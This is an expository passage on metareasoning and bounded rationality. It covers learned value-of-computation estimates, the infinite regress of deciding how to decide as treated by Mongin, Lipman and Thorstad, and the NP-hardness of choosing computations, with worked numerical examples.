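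Callaway and colleagues try to avoid most of that work with a method called Bayesian metalevel policy search. They start from two quantities that are easier to calculate than the true VOC: the myopic value, leaving out the computation's cost, and the value of perfect information. As long as more computation never makes the decision worse on average, the true improvement lies somewhere between the two. The method estimates the VOC of a computation as

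w₁ × (myopic value) + w₂ × (value of perfect information) + w₃ × (value of perfect information about what this computation concerns) − w₄ × (cost of the computation)

The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, because the agent may have to carry out later computations as well as this one.

The example of the pump that may not fit the buyer's socket shows how this can correct the myopic mistake. Measuring only the plug has a myopic value of zero, but perfect information is worth 2, and each measurement costs 0.5. Suppose w₂ is 1, w₄ is 2 and the other weights are zero. The estimated VOC of the first measurement is then 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. After measuring the plug, the buyer still estimates a VOC of 1 for measuring the socket, so she continues. Once she has measured both, she has nothing left to learn, so the estimate is negative and she stops.

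The same weights would do badly with a pump that has ten fittings, where only all ten measurements together show whether it fits. The estimate would be 1 before every measurement, so she would make all ten, at a total cost of 5. Her expected payoff after costs would be 2, when she could have taken the safe option worth 5 without measuring anything. Good weights therefore depend on the kind of problem, and the agent has to learn them. Callaway and colleagues do this by trying different weights in simulated runs and using the results to choose which to try next.

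They tested the method on three problems. The first was the stock forecaster's problem of when to stop gathering evidence. The learned policy scored at most 5.2% below the best possible policy, whatever the penalty for each computation.

In the second, the agent chooses among two to five options and can simulate any of them before deciding. In the third, it plans a route through a branching tree. Each point on the tree brings a gain or loss of 1, and the agent can pay to find out which before it sets off. Average scores after the cost of computing were:

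| Policy | Choosing among options | Planning a route (per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for large trees |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | Not tested |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.74 |

The learned weights reached 98.4% of the best policy's score on trees small enough for the researchers to find that policy. The blinkered policy was slightly better at choosing among options but clearly worse at planning.

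The deep Q-network, a neural network that learned by trial and error without the value-of-information quantities, scored lower than the method that used them, despite having more than five times as much training. Much of that method's success therefore came from the quantities Callaway and colleagues supplied, which the agent only had to learn how to weigh. The method also assumes that the agent has an exact model of how its computations will change its beliefs. Calculating the value of perfect information exactly takes exponentially longer as the number of unknowns grows, so larger problems would need an approximation.

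### How close a learner can get

The evidence so far comes from particular tasks, but Russell and Subramanian prove a more general result about agents like their mail sorter. The agent doesn't know the best decision procedures in advance, so it learns a procedure for each possible running time from a sample of past letters. It estimates how good each procedure is, then builds the sequence that is best according to those estimates.

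Suppose each learned procedure is at most ε worse than the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is off by at most ε_q. Then the learned program l falls short of the best program by a limited amount:

V(l_opt) − V(l) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

The proof takes the best possible sequence and replaces each procedure in it with the learned one that has the same running time. The value of a sequence is a weighted average of the qualities of its procedures, so the replacement lowers the value by at most ε. But the agent might build another sequence that it wrongly estimates to be better. It may overestimate that sequence by up to ε_q and underestimate the one with the replacements by up to ε_q, so this mistake lowers the value by at most 2ε_q more.

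If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.04 on a scale where perfect sorting scores 1. This guarantee can fail if the sample of letters was unrepresentative. If the best program has five procedures, and each learned procedure and each estimate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being further off than assumed, the guarantee holds with a probability of more than 99%. Estimating one procedure's quality to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence takes about 38,000 letters, according to a standard statistical bound.

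Russell and Subramanian assume that the running times and the distribution of deadlines are already known, though they expect similar results when the agent must learn these too. The theorem also requires future letters to resemble past ones. The agent learns one sequence and uses it for every letter. The theorem therefore shows that a learner can come close to bounded optimality, but not that it needs a selector that looks at each problem's features.

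### Trusting hypotheses by their record

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do without the assumption that future problems resemble past ones. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and has a list of hypotheses about how to make them. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent makes its own choice and its own estimate of the reward. It is rational, in their sense, if it meets two conditions:

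- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, meaning that the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate, it must have tested that hypothesis by following its advice. The total shortfall between what the hypothesis promised and what the tests paid must grow without limit.

This method handles a repeated version of Savage's bet on a digit of pi. In each round, the agent can take 60 cents or a gamble that pays a dollar if a remote binary digit of pi is 1 and nothing if it is 0. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, the gamble pays 50 cents on average. A hypothesis that recommends the gamble and predicts 90 cents falls short by an average of 40 cents per test, so the agent has good reason to reject it. A hypothesis that recommends the sure 60 cents and predicts 60 cents never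 falls short, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate must be at least 60 cents, and because it can't keep overestimating, it must also earn that much on average. It can do so only by taking the sure money in almost every round.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by running an auction among the hypotheses in every round. The agent follows the highest bidder's advice. That hypothesis pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward, so it loses money if it promised too much. No hypothesis can bid more money than it has. Each one also gets a small allowance each round, so even a hypothesis with a poor record eventually gets another chance.

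The agent may take a very long time to find a good hypothesis. One allowance that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest gives the i-th hypothesis on the list 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis always bids 0.5 and earns 0.5, while the tenth would earn 1. The tenth can't win until it has saved more than 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10^21 rounds. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also satisfies their conditions and reduces the wait to about 660 rounds. Both agents count as rational, because the theory only requires good behaviour in the limit.

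This limitation is deliberate. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell an agent how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing on any given problem. Russell and Subramanian's standard does concern what a program achieves in limited time, but programs that meet it are generally hard to design. An agent that meets the weaker standard is much easier to construct, although it always needs somewhat more computing time than the limit it sets for its hypotheses.

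### Unfamiliar problems

All these guarantees are relative to what the agent starts with. Russell and Subramanian's learner competes with the best program its machine can build from a given language of rules, and the agent in the auction considers only the hypotheses on its list. An agent can enlarge its repertoire. *DaSAThco* (2025), for example, uses a language model to generate new combinations of SAT heuristics before a selector learns to choose among them. But the selector still has to use the features it has to predict how well those combinations will perform.

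Features matter most when the new problems differ from the old ones. Suppose someone has sorted only reversed lists of 4 and 8 numbers. According to the pilot measurements, cocktail sort takes about 23 seconds on the shorter list and 34 on the longer one, and merge sort takes about 23 and 40. If length is her only feature and she extends both trends in a straight line, she will predict that a reversed list of 64 numbers takes about 188 seconds with cocktail sort and 279 with merge sort. She will choose cocktail sort, which will take ten minutes longer than merge sort would have. If she also sorts a reversed list of 16 numbers and adds the square of the length as a feature, her predictions for the list of 64 will be about 1,028 seconds for cocktail sort and 579 for merge sort, so she will choose merge sort.

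Lieder and Griffiths gave their model features of this kind, including squares and logarithms, because computer scientists already know how sorting times grow. The model only had to learn which of them were useful. Their participants had no such list, so the model doesn't explain how people arrive at good features, which is the part of the problem that Rice called nebulous.

Engineers have the same difficulty. One tool computes 95 hand-designed features for constraint problems, in which a solver assigns values to variables under given restrictions. Such features take a lot of work to design and often don't carry over to other kinds of problem, according to *Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation* (2026). The text-embeddings paper that quotes Rice takes a more general approach, using a text model to convert a problem's description into numbers. It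 reports that these numbers distinguish problems well enough for effective selection. If that holds up widely, selectors in different fields could at least share their features, though each would still have to learn which solver suits which problem.

Some existing selectors fall back on a default when they aren't confident in their predictions. This limits how badly they do on unfamiliar problems, but the default is a fixed heuristic chosen by someone else.

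### One selector or one way of learning

Two agents with the same tools and features will tend to arrive at similar predictions if they meet the same kinds of problem and keep exploring, because any differences in their initial beliefs matter less as experience accumulates. If one has sorted only short lists and the other only long ones, they may never agree, even though they learn in the same way.

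In Callaway and colleagues' method, the best weights can depend heavily on the cost of computation. The researchers calculated the true VOC for the problem of when to stop and found the weights that best reproduced it. When a computation cost 0.001, the weights were 0.76 for the value of perfect information, 0.46 for the myopic value and 4.5 for the cost. When it cost 0.1, they were 0, 1 and 1. In another problem, about dividing weather simulations among cities, the best weights depended little on the number of cities or simulations.

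Agents that learn together can end up behaving even more differently. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two of their agents play a game such as the prisoner's dilemma against each other, they can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. One pair of agents might nearly always cooperate while another pair nearly always betrays, although all four meet the same standard.

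A selector can also learn in more than one way. Lieder and Griffiths's model revises its predictions after each problem, Callaway and colleagues' method tunes its weights in simulations beforehand, and the auction rewards hypotheses whose promised results materialise. All three favour what has worked before, which is sensible only if past results are some guide to future ones. If they are, reasoners have good reason to converge on favouring what has worked. They could still differ in which problems they treat as similar and in how soon they give up on a strategy that has failed.

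## Does deciding how to decide ever stop?

A selector is a way of deciding, so an agent could ask whether it is the right one. Someone saving for retirement has to decide how much to put aside this year. She could guess, use an online calculator or pay an adviser, so she also has to decide how to decide. She could compare calculators with advisers by reading reviews or asking a friend, which is another choice to make first. Thorstad (2022) also starts from retirement saving in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*. Each time he enlarges the problem to include the choice of how to solve it, there is again a question of how to solve the enlarged problem.

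Economists meet this difficulty when they try to explain imperfect choices. They often say that the best action costs too much to find, and then assume that people use the best procedure for finding a reasonably good one. Lipman asks why someone who chooses actions imperfectly would choose procedures perfectly. The regress can be written as an argument with six premises:

1. Finding the best action can cost a bounded agent more than it gains, so the agent should use a procedure that balances the quality of its choice against the cost of choosing.
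2. Finding the procedure with the best balance has a cost of its own, which that balance leaves out.
3. To take this cost into account, the agent needs a procedure for choosing procedures, and finding the best one of those has a cost too.
4. The same is true at every higher level.
5. An agent decides rationally only if it has deliberated about the costs at every level.
6. A bounded agent can't deliberate at infinitely many levels.

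It follows that no bounded agent decides rationally.

The sixth premise looks safest. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, points out that infinitely many stages can fit into a finite time if each is short enough. If the first level took a minute, the second half a minute, the third a quarter and so on, the agent would finish within two minutes. But real brains and computers can't keep halving the time they need for a step, so this doesn't help a bounded agent. Most replies to the argument reject the fifth premise.

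### Harmless and vicious regresses

In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress to argue against the view that intelligent action always comes from intelligent planning. Planning can itself be intelligent or stupid, so on that view intelligent planning would need earlier intelligent planning, and so on without end. Ryle thought this showed the view was absurd.

Mongin replies that a theory can lead to an infinite regress without being absurd. Game theorists often assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know this, and so on forever. Nobody has to think through all these levels, and common knowledge has an equivalent definition that doesn't mention infinity.

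His test for decisions is whether the recommendation eventually stops changing. If the saver would choose the adviser after thinking at the third level and at every higher level, her regress is harmless. It is vicious if each new level overturns the recommendation of the one below.

### A firm that pays for its own planning

Mongin uses a simple model of a firm to argue that optimising can fail this test. He adapts the model from more abstract work he published with Bernard Walliser in 1988. The firm's only input is labour, and it wants a rule for how much to produce at each wage. It pays programmers the same wage as everyone else to work out the rule. The first calculation ignores the programmers' pay. A second subtracts that pay but ignores its own cost, and so on.

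In an invented example, the wage is either low or high, and the firm's profits before it pays any programmers are:

| | Large output | Small output |
|---|---|---|
| Low wage | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| High wage | $40,000 | $60,000 |

At the first level, the best rule is to produce the large amount when the wage is low and the small amount when it is high. Suppose a rule that always gives the same answer requires one programmer, and a rule with two possible answers requires two. A programmer costs $1,000 at the low wage and $3,000 at the high one.

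If the wage is low, the two-answer rule leaves the firm with $98,000 after it pays the programmers. The rule "always large" would leave it with $99,000. If the wage is high, "always small" leaves $57,000, and the two-answer rule leaves $54,000. So the best second-level rule is to adopt "always large" at the low wage and "always small" at the high one. But this second-level rule also has two possible answers, so it takes two programmers as well. When the firm subtracts their pay at the third level, a simpler second-level rule does better, and the same thing happens at each level after that. At the low wage, the firm's profits are:

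| Level | If the firm keeps the rule from the level below | If it switches to a one-answer rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $98,000 | $99,000 |
| 3 | $97,000 | $98,000 |
| 4 | $96,000 | $97,000 |

Each switch earns the firm $1,000 more than not switching would, but each level costs it at least $1,000. A firm that paid for all these levels would use up its profit after about a hundred.

Mongin's general result is that either the best first-level rule is the same at every wage or the regress never settles at any wage. He assumes that a rule costs more the more distinct decisions it includes, and that the wage affects costs at every level. Each level could have its own kind of programmer, as long as their wages stayed in fixed proportion, but the regress would change completely if some costs didn't depend on the wage.

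Mongin needs one more principle, which he calls reflective coherence, to conclude that optimising is irrational in these circumstances. The principle is that a way of deciding should lead to the same conclusion whether the agent applies it only to the outside circumstances or also to how the agent is applying it. Mongin says that this is an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and that it works only if the burden of proof is on those who think optimising is rational.

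Mongin's result is weaker than it first appears, because only the rules in his example keep changing. At every level, the firm still produces the large amount when the wage is low and the small amount when it is high. The firm's regress is harmless under a looser test that requires only these first-level decisions to converge. Mongin mentions this test but finds it less plausible.

The apparent saving at each level is also odd, because somebody still has to look at the wage to choose between "always large" and "always small", and the firm doesn't pay for that work until the next level. Suppose instead that the firm had to adopt one rule before it knew the wage, with both wages equally likely. The two-answer rule would earn $76,000 on average after programming costs, and either one-answer rule would earn $68,000. The firm would do best to adopt the two-answer rule and keep it, paying only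 once to compare the rules. The regress in the example depends on the firm choosing its rule again each time it sees the wage.

### Lipman's growing set of options

Lipman asks whether a modeller can ever finish describing the agent's options. His agent is again choosing between $100 and the gamble that a 500-digit number isn't prime. Each time the modeller adds a way for the agent to reduce his uncertainty, the addition brings new uncertainty:

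| Set | Options it adds | What the agent is then unsure about |
|---|---|---|
| D₀ | Take the $100, or take the gamble | Whether the number is prime |
| D₁ | Run a test first, or look for small factors | How long the test takes, and whether his computer can run it |
| D₂ | Time the test on a shorter number first, or buy a book of algorithms | Whether the timing is a good guide, and whether the book is any use |

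Each set of options contains all the earlier ones, so the agent can always take the $100 without computing anything. The modeller looks for a fixed point, a set that already includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options in it.

The set that combines D₀, D₁, D₂ and all the later sets with finite numbers usually isn't a fixed point. Consider a procedure that investigates one question from each level in turn, starting at the bottom and never stopping. Each set covers questions only up to some level, so none of them contains this procedure, and neither does the combined set. But someone who can investigate a question from any level can follow it.

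Because it may seem unfair to include a procedure that never finishes, Lipman also gives one with only two steps. For example, the agent might first estimate how many minutes the test would take and, if the answer is k, then investigate a question from level k. Because k could be any whole number, no single set in the list contains this procedure either.

The combined set is a fixed point under stricter assumptions: the number of steps is limited, and each computation has finitely many possible results and depends on finitely many sources of uncertainty. An agent with a deadline and an ordinary computer would probably meet these conditions. Lipman doesn't want to rely on them, because many problems have no obvious time limit.

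He instead continues the sequence past infinity using ordinal numbers, which count positions beyond the end of an infinite list. After 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and many more. The combined set is D_ω. The next set adds the procedures that D_ω lacks, such as the two-step one. These bring further uncertainty, so the construction continues.

Deciding how to decide eventually stops because a single procedure can use only countably many levels, meaning no more than there are whole numbers. Suppose the agent writes his computations in a language with countably many expressions, and each computation depends on finitely many sources of uncertainty. Then the procedure has only countably many possible results across all its steps, so the same limit applies to its levels.

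The sequence stops growing by ω₁, the first ordinal with uncountably many positions below it. Any countable list of positions below ω₁ lies under some other position that is also below ω₁, so every procedure the agent could follow at ω₁ was already in an earlier set. For larger languages, Lipman proves that the sequence stops at some later ordinal.

### What the fixed point secures

At the fixed point, the modeller has included all the agent's options and all his uncertainty about them. Lipman argues that the modeller can then consistently assume that the agent chooses the option he perceives as best. The agent's perceptions may be badly wrong, but the model leaves out no better alternative. The modeller, not the agent, goes through the sequence of sets, and needs to assume little more than that adding new options doesn't change how the agent sees the old ones.

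This answers the objection that it is inconsistent to model limited rationality by assuming an optimal procedure. But it doesn't give the agent a procedure he could run, because the proof shows that suitable options and perceptions exist without showing how to construct them. Lipman says that explaining where the perceptions come from is an important and difficult problem.

They may depend on details that have nothing to do with the payoffs. One of his examples is a player with 45,000 strategies, the first of which is always worse than the second. She is likely to notice this and avoid the first strategy. If someone moves the better strategy to row 20,000, she is less likely to notice, although the game is the same.

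The theorem is therefore compatible with almost any way of thinking. A person who takes the $100 immediately and a person who spends a year writing software to test the number may both be choosing the option they perceive as best. A person who follows a fixed heuristic also fits if following it seems best to her. The theorem supports a common form for models of bounded agents, but it gives no reason to expect the agents themselves to share a method.

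Trammell (2021) reaches a similar result about uncertainty over how one ought to choose. Someone may be unsure which decision theory is correct, unsure how to act under that uncertainty, and so on. If she measures how choiceworthy acts are on a numerical scale and accepts certain other criteria, her hierarchy of uncertainty converges to precise values for any finite set of acts. Weaker criteria are enough if the hierarchy continues through the infinite ordinals. Even the stronger criteria do not single out a decision theory, so here too the regress can end without everyone reaching the same method.

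Lipman and Mongin reach different conclusions largely because Lipman asks whether the set of options stops growing, while Mongin asks whether the best rule stays the same. Lipman's agent can also choose from the finished set without using any resources, whereas Mongin's firm pays for every choice of rule.

### Judging each level separately

Thorstad wants to know which decision problems bounded agents face and what it would be rational to do in them. He doubts that they face anything like the problems at the end of these infinite sequences. This is a good objection to a theory of how people think, but a weaker one to Lipman's theory, which is a tool for modellers.

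He treats the regress together with another paradox, which he calls the problem of rational irrationality. A traveller wants a hotel room under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast included. She books the first room that meets all four conditions. This is often a sensible way to search, but it can make her reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one near her price limit. A rational way of deciding seems to have led her to an irrational choice.

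Many theorists, following Simon, say that the booking is rational because a rational procedure produced it. Thorstad thinks this view hides mistakes. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Accepting quick answers without checking them may still be a good policy. Suppose quick answers to puzzles like this are wrong one time in ten, a mistake costs 20 cents, and checking takes effort worth 3 cents. Checking would save 2 cents on average, which is less than the effort is worth. But "10 cents" is still the wrong answer, and Thorstad wants to be able to call the belief irrational even though the policy that led to it is rational.

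He therefore judges the booking and the way of deciding separately. Each is rational if no alternative to it has a higher expected utility, but the cost of thinking affects only the comparison between ways of deciding. The traveller decided rationally and booked irrationally, which is not paradoxical.

The same separation stops the regress because it contradicts the fifth premise. Whether the saver is right to consult an adviser doesn't depend on how she chose between advisers and calculators, or on whether she thought about that choice. She faces a problem at a higher level only if she has options there, and Thorstad suspects that most people face only the first few levels. At a very high level, it may be rational to do nothing because any deliberation would take too much effort and be too unreliable. At the second level, people may rely largely on feelings that come with thinking, such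 as a sense that an answer isn't quite right, and these feelings need no further calculation.

Jon Elster had proposed a simpler solution, which was to stop deliberating at some level and satisfice. Thorstad replies that a satisficer has to set an aspiration level, order her options and decide when to lower her aspirations, and she could deliberate about any of these. Satisficing therefore doesn't explain why she should stop deliberating, although stopping may well be right.

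Thorstad's own account explains why stopping can be rational, but it can give an agent two verdicts that she can't act on together. Suppose a rule of thumb is the best way for the saver to decide, and by following it she would save $3,000 when the best amount is $5,000. On his account, she should use the rule and she should also save $5,000. But she couldn't find out that $5,000 is the best amount without doing the calculation she should skip. His theory gives agents a single standard, maximising expected utility at each level, but they still need a method for meeting it.

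### When stopping is rational

People stop deciding how to decide after a few levels. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), Hanti Lin tries to explain what could make it rational to stop there. His solution draws on adaptive rationality, the idea that a way of deciding is rational when it suits the agent's environment. The solution is externalist, meaning that a standard can apply to an agent whatever she believes about it. A stopping point can therefore be rational even if the agent has no further reasoning to support it.

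For example, a shopper might always visit three shops and then buy from the cheapest. If prices in her town vary little, three shops are enough, whether or not she has thought about it. If she moves to a town where prices vary widely, the same habit makes her stop too early. On an externalist view, the habit has become worse, although she reasons as she did before.

Critics of externalism find this unfair, since she can't tell from her own thoughts which kind of town she is in. They want her to have a reason for stopping that she could recognise herself. But to recognise it as a good reason she would have to assess it, and the same demand would apply to that assessment. The regress is therefore an argument for accepting an external standard at some point. Bounded optimality supplies one by judging a program by its results, whatever the program can infer about itself.

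### The case against metareasoning

Ortega and colleagues use the regress to reject metareasoning as a definition of bounded rationality. A perfectly rational agent looks for the policy π with the highest utility U(π). Because the search is too expensive, a metareasoning agent looks for the policy with the highest value of

U(π) − C(π)

where C(π) is the cost of evaluating the policy. If U′(π) stands for the whole expression, the agent is again looking for the policy with the highest value of a function, which is the kind of problem it was trying to avoid. This new search has costs C′(π) that the agent hasn't subtracted, and subtracting them creates another problem of the same kind. Ortega and colleagues add that the metalevel problem is typically harder than the original one. They conclude that an agent can't fully understand its own resources for deliberation, but they allow that agents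 can still use metareasoning.

Their alternative is an agent that is interrupted while trying to maximise utility. It produces a series of answers, each the best for a larger amount of computation, without knowing how much it will be allowed. When it is interrupted, it acts on its latest answer.

This objection is strong against an agent that has to maximise U − C exactly, but much weaker against a program that estimates the value of its next computation with a crude formula and stops when the estimate is negative. Russell and Wefald's Othello program did well with a shortcut of this kind. The program didn't account for the time spent applying the formula, but that time can be small enough to ignore even if the agent hasn't calculated it.

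The interrupted agent doesn't choose when to stop, but it still relies on a search method and an order for working through its answers, neither of which it has deliberated about. If it had to justify these by deliberation, the regress would begin again. Ortega and colleagues' model also applies most naturally when a clock or a rival causes the interruption, whereas the retirement saver could go on comparing advisers for years.

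### A policy the agent doesn't deliberate about

An agent always decides in some way, but it needn't have chosen that way of deciding. The regress argument works only if it must have. For example, a chess player might spend a thirtieth of her remaining time on an ordinary move and twice as long when there are several captures to consider. This is a compiled policy, which she picked up through practice. During a game, she doesn't ask whether a thirtieth is the right fraction, so she has no further decision to make.

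She could still ask that question after the tournament. She might look through her games, find that she often ran short of time, and change the fraction to a fortieth. She would review the games by habit too, perhaps looking only at the ones she lost, and she could question that habit another day. She can question any of her policies at some time, but each time she relies on others that she isn't questioning.

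Lieder and Griffiths's learned selector ends the regress in the same way. It predicts each strategy's reward and running time without first deciding whether the predictions are worthwhile. Experience changes its weights, but the procedure for changing them is fixed.

Mongin himself describes a policy of this kind, in which a firm optimises up to some level and then, at every higher level, keeps the rule from the level below. Its regress would settle at once. He offers this as a reply to the claim that every way of deciding has the same problem as optimising. He calls such routines boundedly rational, but says they may be grossly inefficient.

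Defenders of optimising might argue that the routine fits their own theory, since people can think only a few levels up anyway. Mongin replies that if people stop optimising at some level, a theory that describes them isn't really an optimising theory. If they go on optimising at higher levels without being aware of it, the theorist has to account for the effort this takes, and the regress returns for the theorist. A defender could accept the first point and say that people optimise only at the lower levels. This is a more modest theory than the one Mongin attacks, but it might still be true of many capable agents.

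A fixed policy can still respond to evidence. The firm that adopts its two-answer rule in advance never reconsiders the rule, but the rule makes it produce less when the wage rises. Thorstad thinks deliberation procedures that always recommend the same action are typically irrational because they ignore evidence, but that objection doesn't apply to this rule.

A bad policy can stop the regress as well as a good one. If the saver always tossed a coin to choose between the calculator and the adviser, she would have no further decision to make, but she might regularly pay for advice she didn't need. How good a stopping point is depends on how well the policy performs, which depends on how she acquired it. Practice, teaching and natural selection can improve a policy without anyone deliberating about how to deliberate. An engineer who designs a policy for a machine does deliberate about this,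 but she relies on policies of her own that she isn't examining at the time.

### Which methods survive

Because of the regress, no agent can choose its method by deliberation at every level. An agent can't follow an instruction to compute only what it has already computed to be worthwhile, because its first computation would break the instruction. An agent that applies the VOC rule must therefore use some estimate of the value of computation that it hasn't checked with the same rule.

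This leaves room for a general method. An agent could apply the VOC rule to every problem it meets, using one quick estimate that it never questions while deciding. But it can't establish that it should use this method by relying on the method alone. A designer might establish this from outside, or the agent might later compare the method's results with those of another method.

Toolboxes and selectors need the same kind of stopping point. Gigerenzer and Brighton think people judge whether recognising a name is a good guide before they rely on it. People have to make that judgment in some way they didn't first deliberate about. So the regress is no reason to prefer fixed heuristics to a general method. If anything, it gives defenders of a general method a reason to say exactly which part of it the agent takes for granted.

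It also doesn't show that capable agents will take the same things for granted. Two chess players might stop deliberating at the same level, but one might habitually use a thirtieth of her remaining time and the other a twentieth. If they played thousands of games under the same clock and adjusted their habits to the results, they might end up with similar fractions. There would be less reason to expect similar fractions if one played mostly five-minute games and the other mostly four-hour games.

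## Does choosing cost more than it saves?

An agent can end the regress with a policy it doesn't question, but following the policy still takes time. A chess player who spends a minute deciding which of two lines to examine has one less minute to examine it. Todd and Gigerenzer object to weighing costs and benefits partly because it can take so much work. Whether they are right depends on how hard it is to choose computations well and how much an agent loses by choosing them roughly.

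Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove that choosing computations perfectly can be very hard. They study three kinds of choice, and they think most metareasoning systems have to make at least one of them.

### Dividing time among problems

One of their examples is a newspaper company with delivery trucks in three cities. Orders arrive by midnight and the trucks need their routes by 5 a.m., so the company has five hours to improve its default routes with an anytime algorithm. It knows exactly how much money each amount of running time would save in each city. The most it can save in five hours is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. If the trucks could wait until 6 a.m., the best plan would be to spend all six hours on the third city, which would save 4. The company therefore can't find the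 best six-hour plan by adding an hour to its best five-hour plan.

Deciding whether the company can reach a given total saving is NP-complete, which means that it is both in NP and NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

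The proof starts from the knapsack problem, which computer scientists already knew to be NP-complete. A hiker's bag holds a limited weight, and she wants to know whether she can pack items worth at least some target value. Conitzer and Sandholm turn each item into an algorithm that saves nothing for as many minutes as the item weighs, and then saves $1 a minute until it has saved the item's value. The time available, in minutes, is the bag's weight limit plus the target value.

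For example, three items weigh 3, 4 and 5 and are worth 4, 5 and 6. The bag holds a weight of 7 and the target value is 9, so the company has 16 minutes in which to save $9. Each minute either goes on set-up or saves at most $1, so saving $9 takes at least 9 minutes and leaves at most 7 for set-up. The first two algorithms need 7 minutes of set-up and can save $9 between them. Any other pair needs at least 8 minutes of set-up, and no single algorithm can save more than $6. The company should therefore run the algorithms that match the items the hiker should pack. The same matching works for any list of items, so a quick way of dividing time would also be a quick way of packing bags.

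The difficulty disappears if every performance profile has diminishing returns. The company can then give each minute to the city where it saves the most, because within each city a later minute never saves more than an earlier one. But Conitzer and Sandholm point out that real algorithms often save nothing while they set up, and that some stall and then improve again. A routing program might change two links of a route at a time until that stops helping, and then find more savings by changing three.

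Even with awkward profiles, the proof doesn't rule out practical ways to find the best division of time. Suppose a company divides 300 minutes among 20 cities in whole minutes. There are about 10^30 ways to do this, but the company can work out the best saving from the first two cities for every total from 0 to 300 minutes, use that table to do the same for three cities, and so on. This takes fewer than a million additions. The table becomes unmanageable only when the number of time steps is enormous.

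### A robot that can test before it digs

Unlike the newspaper company, the agent in another of the problems doesn't know what its computations will achieve. The agent is a robot that can dig for metal at one of three sites or not dig at all. Not digging is worth 1 because it saves the cost of digging, while digging and finding nothing is worth 0. The robot has 5 units of time for tests before it decides.

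| Metal | Chance that it is there | Worth if found | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| Silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

The tests for silver and copper are always right. The gold test comes out positive 14 times in 15 if there is gold, and once in 15 if there isn't.

Without any tests, digging is worth 0.625 for gold, 1.5 for silver and 1 for copper, so the robot should dig for silver. The gold test is positive with probability (14/15 × 1/8) + (1/15 × 7/8) = 7/40. After a positive result the chance of gold is 2/3, so digging for it is worth 3.33, slightly more than digging for silver would be worth if the robot were certain to find it.

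The best policy is to test for silver first. If the result is positive, the robot should test for gold, and otherwise for copper.

- If there is silver, the robot can count on 3, and a positive gold test would raise that to 3.33. This is worth 33/40 × 3 + 7/40 × 3.33 = 3.058 on average.
- If there is no silver, the copper test is positive half the time and the robot gets 2. Otherwise it doesn't dig and gets 1. The average is 1.5.

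The two cases are equally likely, so the policy is worth 2.279, about half as much again as digging for silver untested. Simpler or differently ordered policies come close to it:

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Dig for silver without testing | 1.5 |
| Test only for silver | 2 |
| Test for gold, then for silver if there seems to be no gold | 2.233 |
| Test for copper, then for silver | 2.25 |
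| Test for silver, then for gold or copper | 2.279 |

Three robots could start with three different tests and finish within about 2% of one another, so competition would put little pressure on them to adopt the same policy. The myopic shortcut also does well here, since the best policy always runs the test that immediately adds the most to the expected value.

Even deciding which test to run first is NP-hard for problems of this type, including when each option has at most one test with two possible results and every option is worth −1, 0 or 1. Conitzer and Sandholm ask only about the first test because a complete plan can be too long to write down. A plan for 20 tests, each with two possible results, has to cover more than a million situations.

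Their proof uses the knapsack problem again. Each uncertain option has a tiny chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth −1, and the agent can always take a safe 0. The agent should therefore choose the set of tests most likely to find a winner in the time it has. Because the individual chances are tiny, the chance of finding at least one winner is almost exactly their sum. Each test is then like a knapsack item whose weight is its running time and whose value is its chance of success.

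### Tests that are useful only together

In the remaining problem, the agent has to find out what situation it is in. A robot comes to a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it should walk away unless it is certain. It has three tests:

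- It can check whether it is inside a building. If it is, the gap is a staircase, but if it isn't, the gap could still be anything.
- It can drop a small object and listen. If it hears the object land, the gap isn't a canyon. If it hears nothing, the gap isn't a staircase.
- It can try to walk around the gap. If it succeeds, the gap isn't a canyon, but a failure rules nothing out.

Where the true situation allows either result, each is equally likely.

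With time for one test, the robot should check for a building, which has an expected value of 1/3 × 1/2 × 2 = 1/3. With time for two, it should start by dropping the object, although that test could never settle the matter alone. If it hears the object land, it should then check for a building; otherwise it should try to walk around. It will identify a staircase half the time when there is one, and a hole a quarter of the time when there is one, for an expected value of 1/3 × 1/2 × 2 + 1/3 × 1/4 × 1 = 5/12. Starting with either of the other tests gives at most 1/3. A myopic robot would check for a building first and lose a fifth of the possible expected value.

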